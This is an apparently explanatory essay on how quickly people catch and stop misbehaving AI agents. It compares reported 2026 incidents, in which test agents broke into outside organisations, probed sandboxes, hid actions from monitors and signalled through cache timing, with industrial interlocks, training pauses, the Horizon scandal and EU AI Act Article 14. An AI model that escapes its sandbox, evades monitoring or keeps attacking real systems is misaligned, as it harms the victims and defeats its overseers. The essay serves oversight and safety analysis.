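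| OpenAI's agents and the German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | | | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | April | Anthropic, in a later review | 23–24 July | Anthropic notified those affected on 27 July and the public on 30 July | Models broke into three organisations, reached several hundred database rows at one, and published a package that ran on 15 systems |
| UK AISI's tests | 25 July | UK AISI | | The public heard on 4 August | None known |

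The developers publicly disclosed the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents within about a week of recognising them, so most of the delay came before they recognised them. The delay was shortest at UK AISI, where network traffic monitoring detected the problem, as it did with Alibaba's ROME. The longest known delay was in Anthropic's tests, where nobody was reading the transcripts for this kind of behaviour.

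Hugging Face's announcement came four days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. An owner who relies on victims to report misdirected behaviour will sometimes get a fast warning, as happened here, but the organisations in Anthropic's incidents could not have given one.

### Why quick catches are missing

The table can't show how fast people usually respond, because firms rarely report a fault that somebody stopped within five minutes. If faults caught late are much more likely to become news, the public record can make late responses look far more common than they are.

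| | Faults | Chance of becoming public | Faults in the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught within an hour | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Caught after more than a week | 100 | 50% | 50 |

People caught 90% of these invented faults within an hour, but in 85% of the published cases they took longer. Someone who read only the published cases would think oversight nearly always failed.

Faults that nobody notices are also missing from the record, and their absence has the opposite effect, making oversight look more reliable than it is. Anthropic's incidents would still be missing if OpenAI's disclosure hadn't prompted the review. The wiki incident became public because reporters found it. Nobody knows which of the two gaps is larger, so the four incidents can't support an estimate of how often oversight works in time.

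Incident databases don't solve this problem, because they mostly depend on the same news. The AI Incident Database describes the OECD's monitor as automatically collecting incidents from news sources. The monitor's entry on Anthropic's tests, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026), is dated 1 September, although the events began in April. Anyone using that date to study trends would place the incident more than four months after it began.

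The detailed reports have gaps too, and the companies involved wrote most of these reports. OpenAI asked METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, to review its incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that the request covered only events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the warnings in May and June, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of those warnings.

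A firm can answer this question better with its own records. It could log every fault, including those an operator fixed in a minute, and search the logs for the first trace of each one. Dating a fault from its first trace rather than the alarm can change the results considerably, as it does for UK AISI. The firm could then see what share of its faults it had stopped before any harm, and whether slow responses tended to come at weekends.

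### Whether these were failures of AI or of test set-up

Many sceptics think the 2026 incidents reveal more about careless testing than about AI. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that an agent is a simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out. He says unpredictable results should be expected if a company lets such a program run for a long time with powerful tools and no supervision. He also warns against treating the models' written reasoning as evidence of plots, because it may not reflect how they reached their answers.

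Newport at first described the agents as a few programs that each launched helpers, which is a normal way to organise such work. He corrected this on 1 September, after outside reviewers' findings implied that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of separate loops. Messages between separate loops are harder to dismiss as part of the design, though he notes that OpenAI had reportedly tuned the model to cooperate.

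SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes a similar case from the security side. It says that the lessons are old ones, such as isolating any system that runs code and watching how machines use their passwords, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while exploring what it could do.

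The set-ups made trouble more likely because the companies had asked the models to hack something and had switched off safeguards they use in released products. OpenAI (2026) says it did this to measure the models' full abilities. A factory that buys a purchasing agent will do neither, so it shouldn't expect break-ins at the same rate. None of the incidents involved a furnace controller or any other machine that runs physical plant.

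Anthropic considers its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model (a harness is the software around a model that lets it act). This explanation fits some runs better than others. The newest of the three models stopped on its own once it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, and continued. A better set-up would have prevented both attacks, but Opus 4.7 would have been more dangerous to leave unsupervised with someone's passwords.

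The incidents also ended without a catastrophe, which sceptics can fairly count as evidence that people and ordinary security measures can still handle such incidents. Hugging Face's team stopped the agents on its own systems, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. But it is too generous to call Anthropic's cases contained, because nobody at Anthropic knew about the attacks while they were happening or could have stopped them.

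OpenAI says that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the Hugging Face attack. This may be true, but OpenAI reached that conclusion after the attack, and it also used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. Detection is also only part of the response. On 27 June, OpenAI had an alert and an explanation and had identified the right agents, but it let them continue.

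People don't respond any faster when the fault is in the set-up rather than the model. Factories also make careless mistakes with passwords and settings, as PocketOS and its cloud host did, and their owners can't count on having tested for the next one. If a misconfigured purchasing agent starts signing contracts on a Friday evening, the supplier will expect payment on Monday whether the model or the settings were at fault.

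## Automatic limits and the decision to stop

Chemical plants and refineries had faults too fast for people to handle long before AI companies did, and their engineers don't count on an operator to notice in time. When they estimate a plant's risk, they commonly assume that an operator who gets a clear alarm and has time to act will still fail about one time in ten. They use automatic equipment for the fastest and most dangerous faults.

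At the mill that makes the factory's wire, this equipment would include an operating limit in the control software that caps the AI's requests, so that a request for 900 degrees sets the furnace to 750. An interlock would block an action until a condition is met, for example by keeping the burners off until a fan has cleared any leaked gas. A shutdown system with no connection to the AI would use its own thermometer, small computer and gas valve to cut off the gas at 780 degrees.

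The shutdown system puts the furnace into a fail-safe state, in which it does no harm even if nobody is running it. This usually means the gas is off and the furnace is cooling down. A spring pushes the gas valve shut and electricity holds it open, so a power cut or a broken wire also closes it.

This equipment responds in the same way whether a drifting sensor, a careless operator or a misdirected AI has made the furnace too hot, which removes the slow step of recognising the cause.

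A limit can even catch a fault that improves the score, like the shortened warm-ups that ruined the mill's lining. The full 12-hour warm-up from 20 to 700 degrees heats the furnace by about 57 degrees an hour. The controller cut ten hours from it, which raised the rate to 340 degrees an hour. A limit of 85 would have prevented this on the first Monday and still allowed the four-hour cut that saved the mill the most money. But setting that limit required knowing that the heating rate mattered, and an engineer who knew that could also have included it in the score.

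### How layers multiply

An independent protection layer is a safeguard that works even if the controller and the other safeguards fail. Suppose the furnace has a dangerous fault once in ten years, and two such layers each fail to stop it one time in a hundred. The chance of an accident in any year is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one accident in 100,000 years. Now suppose both layers read the same thermometer, which fails one time in a hundred. When it fails, neither layer acts, so the chance is at least

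0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

or about one accident in 1,000 years. A single layer would have done as well, so the mill has paid for a second one and got almost nothing for it.

The "one time in a hundred" depends on maintenance. A shutdown valve can sit open for years, and nobody knows it has stuck until someone tries to close it. If valves of this type stick once in 50 years on average and the mill tests its valve every year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the valve is out of action about 1% of the time. With a test every five years, the figure is nearly 5%. If both layers were that unreliable, the mill could expect an accident about once in 4,000 years instead of once in 100,000.

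In practice, layers of protection can fail together for mundane reasons. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank and the vapour exploded. The gauge that operators watched had stuck, so their screen showed a steady level while the tank filled. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The gauge had stuck 14 times in the previous three and a half months, so the site had ample warning that it was relying heavily on the switch.

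Automatic shutdowns also happen when nothing is wrong, and an owner tired of false alarms may be tempted to disconnect the system. A common remedy is to install three sensors and shut down when at least two detect a fault. One faulty sensor then can't stop the plant or prevent a shutdown on its own. If each sensor misses a fault one time in a hundred, independently of the others, at least two of them miss it about three times in 10,000.

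### Two AI controllers in real plants

Google's data centres need a lot of electricity for cooling. In 2016 its AI laboratory DeepMind had a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to use them. By 2018 the system was making the adjustments itself at several sites. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, by Gamble and Gao, describes how this worked.

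Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different settings would affect energy use. It discards any option whose effects it can't predict confidently, then checks the best remaining one against limits the operators wrote. The data centre's control system checks that option again, using its own limits, before changing anything. If something goes wrong, control passes to the rules that ran the cooling before, and operators can switch to those rules at any time.

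DeepMind reported that energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. It also said it had deliberately limited the AI's operating range, so Google gave up some savings for safety.

In early 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, tried an AI controller at a chemical plant then owned by the materials company JSR. For 35 days, the controller ran a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had worked the column's valves by hand because ordinary automatic control couldn't keep the product pure and the liquid at the right level while making the most of waste heat. The AI had learned on a simulator, and engineers had checked it against past operating data. It worked through the plant's existing control system, and the operators could take over again.

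The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently in 2023 after a trial of about a year, and reported 40% lower steam use than under manual control. DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane reported energy savings of 9% and 13% from AI control at two commercial sites in 2022. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that several of its AI controllers were running part of a gas plant for the Saudi oil company Aramco and had cut steam use by 10 to 15%.

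The companies published these results themselves, and a firm whose controller did badly would have had less reason to publish. Even so, the savings are large enough that some of them are probably real. The safety record is much weaker evidence, because by the rule of three, a year without an accident only puts the upper bound on the accident rate at three a year, far above one in 100,000 years. Confidence that such a plant is safe has to come mainly from its layers of protection and from testing them.

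Both plants suit this method well. A few temperatures, pressures and levels show whether the equipment is in danger, and engineers know from long experience what those readings should be. The AI can't keep a spring-loaded valve from closing. If the AI has to stop, older rules or human operators can do its job, less efficiently but well enough.

### Why software agents are harder to limit

A furnace can be limited to 750 degrees, but no similar numerical limit can define which files a software agent may delete. Deleting 4,000 files is right when the agent is clearing out an old backup and disastrous when the files are the only copy of the company's accounts, yet the command may look the same in both cases.

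Permissions can also be harmless separately and dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read customer records and send email can leak the records, which it couldn't do with only one of those permissions. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, so no one will review them all.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do harm. An agent halted halfway through the payroll may have paid half the staff, and restarting it from the beginning would pay them twice. Database engineers solved part of this problem decades ago with the transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. Transactions work well inside one database, but they can't undo an email that has been sent or an order that a supplier has received.

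Unlike a furnace, an AI agent may also look for a way around its automatic limits. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. Repeated attempts weaken the protection that layered barriers provide. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through a barrier. After 1,000 independent attempts, the agent has a 63% chance of having got through. If it keeps its place after passing the first barrier, it can then work on a second one of the same kind, and needs only about 2,000 attempts on average to pass both. It would need about a million on average if it had to pass both in the same attempt.

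The second barrier adds far more protection if something stops the agent between the two. If passing the first barrier triggers a shutdown 99 times out of 100, the agent rarely gets to try the second. Anthropic admits that its hacking tests had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added something about as close to an interlock as software allows, a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

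Such a classifier is independent only if the agent can't get around it too. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

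OpenAI has also had teams of agents attack its own barriers. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. In one experiment, described in The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in processor cache timing, a channel few engineers would have thought to block, with no network connection or shared file. OpenAI says it found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while staying hidden from its monitors.

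OpenAI now trains its most capable models with no internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead. Removing a connection is simpler than listing everything an agent mustn't do with it. A purchasing agent can't work this way, though, because its job is to deal with suppliers.

### Caps, permissions and undoing mistakes

A firm can still give its agents partial equivalents of a plant's safeguards. A spending cap is closest to an operating limit, and it puts a ceiling on the cost of a slow response:

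largest loss = daily cap × days until someone stops the agent

If the paperclip factory lets its purchasing agent spend $5,000 a day, an agent that goes wrong on Friday evening can spend at most $15,000 by Monday evening. Thirty agents with the same cap could spend $450,000, so the factory needs a cap on the total as well. The bank should enforce both caps, because an agent might be able to change a limit stored in its own settings.

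A cap limits only what it measures, so a spending cap may not stop an AI system from signing a five-year contract that costs nothing on the day, and it won't stop the system from deleting a database, which is free. For these actions the firm needs least privilege, which means giving the system only the access its task requires. At PocketOS, the system could not have deleted the database if its password had worked only for web domains.

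Firms often grant access permanently because it saves trouble. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they have cut back this standing access since their agents became more capable. An agent that needs the customer database for two hours a week could have a password that works only for those two hours, which would cut the time in which it could misuse the password by 99%. The risk would fall by less, since an agent is probably most likely to damage a database while working on it.

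Making actions reversible lengthens the time to harm. The factory could keep deleted files for 30 days and hold large orders for a day before sending them. If somebody reviews the deletions every week and has a 50% chance of noticing a bad one each time, four independent reviews would catch about 94% of bad deletions before the files are gone. This safeguard works only if the agent cannot permanently erase the stored files.

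A firm can let an agent make some mistakes with files and orders and then undo them, but it has to block disclosures of secrets in advance. Once an agent has sent a customer list to a stranger, deleting the message doesn't make the list secret again.

Physical plants may also need these measures soon. Anthropic has begun previewing a shared specification for letting AI agents operate physical devices safely, with research labs and manufacturers as the first users. An agent that can answer email and run a furnace would need the plant's protection layers as well as limits on its accounts.

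### The price of stopping

Automatic limits stop only behaviour that someone thought to specify in advance. A person has to decide whether to stop the system in all other cases, and that decision depends heavily on the losses that stopping would cause.

Suppose an engineer at the mill thinks there is a 5% chance that the controller is damaging the lining. A new lining costs $260,000, so the expected loss from carrying on is $13,000. If stopping means letting the furnace go cold and losing $20,000 of production, carrying on makes sense. But if the mill can put an operator back on the burners for $500, she should switch the controller off whenever the chance of damage is above about 0.2%. Owners who keep a cheap fallback, as Google and the Japanese plant did, therefore make it much easier for their staff to act on a weak suspicion.

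The person who decides whether to stop the furnace may have different incentives from the owner. An operator who stops it unnecessarily has to explain a $20,000 loss the next morning. Even if the stop prevented an accident, the operator may have to explain the same loss, because nobody will see the accident that was avoided. Operators in this position will wait for more evidence than the owner would want.

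Toyota made stopping the line less of a personal risk for its assembly workers. When workers see a problem, they pull a cord and a team leader comes to look. The line stops if the leader can't resolve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, so the worker only has to report a doubt.

OpenAI adopted a similar rule after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitors page the safety, security and research teams if they find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

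Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's text leaves it to people. The difference would matter if nobody responded to an alert overnight. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting the activity, so nearly an hour could pass before anyone has to stop anything.

People can also defeat such a rule by dismissing alarms too readily. Anthropic uses automatic monitors to look for flawed training environments, the practice tasks in which its models learn by trial and error. It found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Most monitors produce many false alarms, and environments were arriving faster than Anthropic could vet them, so a hurried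 reviewer had reason to believe that the next flag was false too.

### Years of rejected warnings at the Post Office

The British Post Office had far more evidence than a few flags, but it rejected warnings about its Horizon system for well over a decade. Horizon was ordinary accounting software from Fujitsu, which the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Faults in the software could make a branch's accounts show that money was missing when it wasn't.

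The sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to make up any shortfall. Many rang the helpline to say that the system must be wrong. The Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having the same trouble, and then prosecuted about 700 people using Horizon's figures. Courts convicted more than 900 people, including those in cases that other authorities brought. Some went to prison, and many others lost their savings or their homes.

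This happened even though information about the faults was available. Fujitsu's engineers kept records of known errors. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, and in 2013 outside investigators appointed by the Post Office reported faults. Yet the Post Office kept defending the system until December 2019, when the High Court ruled that the original version had not been remotely robust. Parliament cancelled most of the remaining convictions by law in 2024. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

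Treating each complaint separately made it easy to reject. Suppose a manager begins by thinking there is a 1% chance that the software invents shortfalls. People accused of theft have a reason to blame the computer, so let each complaint be only twice as likely if the software is faulty as if it is sound. One complaint raises the probability to about 2%. Ten independent complaints raise it to 91%, because the odds double each time:

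(1 / 99) × 2^10 ≈ 10 to 1

A manager who considers ten complaints one at a time, starting from 1% each time, will reject all ten. The sub-postmasters couldn't combine the evidence either if each believed nobody else had the problem.

English courts made matters worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The sub-postmasters had to provide that evidence, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records. The courts' presumption is the opposite of OpenAI's rule, under which an unresolved doubt is enough reason to stop.

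Each conviction also made the consequences of admitting the fault more serious. In 2000, the Post Office could have corrected some accounts and apologised, but ten years later an admission would have called hundreds of criminal cases into question. Meanwhile the sub-postmasters bore the losses from the errors, so the people who could have stopped it thought they had little to lose by carrying on.

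Horizon had no goal of its own, and its faults were errors rather than misdirected behaviour. But an AI system that does its owner's accounts or judges its owner's staff could create a similar situation, in which the people affected would notice a problem first and the owner would have a reason not to believe them.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped when their agents caused trouble in the summer of 2026, although OpenAI had let its agents carry on after an alert in June. By August the Hugging Face attack was public and the victim was another technology company with its own records, so the two developers couldn't dismiss it the way the Post Office had dismissed a shopkeeper's complaint. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed an open letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow development if necessary, and both companies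 endorsed the letter.

OpenAI first paused any run in its research clusters that let its top models execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could restart. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

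| What the company stopped | How long | Whether it has ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Yes, by 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Not given | Yes, on 28 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Mostly, by 31 August |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
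| Anthropic: the first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Due to end in January 2027 |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives 28 August as the restart date. Anthropic said at the end of August that some environments would stay paused until people had reviewed them or a better classifier was ready. It doesn't seem to have announced when the last of them resumed. OpenAI disclosed the October restart only on 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not know that the pause was over.

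Anthropic's delay to its next model differs from the other pauses because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

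The companies describe these decisions as expensive. OpenAI speaks of great cost and delays, and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in a six-week delay.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how investors saw the announcement, but it does suggest that a six-week delay didn't frighten shareholders.

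Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. It still believes something was postponed because, by its account, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

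The pauses are good evidence that large AI companies can stop profitable work when they are alarmed enough, but weaker evidence that they will stop in time, because the August and September pauses came after agents had already got out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad-hoc decisions to slow down". A factory owner would also find it hard to copy the companies, because a factory that stops its purchasing agent may run out of steel, while OpenAI could stop its training runs without keeping customers waiting.

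### What European law will require

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The European Union's AI Act will impose some requirements of this kind on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas or electricity, and some AI used in hiring and managing workers. An agent that buys steel for a paperclip factory would probably fall outside this category.

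Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected results;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
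- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has done;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties address real failures. Knight Capital's staff had no written procedure for an emergency, and the Tempe operator's supervisors rarely reviewed her videos.

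The article requires more than a stop button can provide, though. A provider can build the button and warn people about relying too much on the machine, but the warning won't keep an operator alert through two years without incident. The article also sets no maximum response time and no minimum share of faults that overseers must catch. A "safe state" is easy to define for a furnace, but the provider has to invent one for an agent that is partway through running the payroll.

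These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them in July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, 2 August 2028. Until then, a European company can use a high-risk system without the stop button that Article 14 will require, unless another law requires one.
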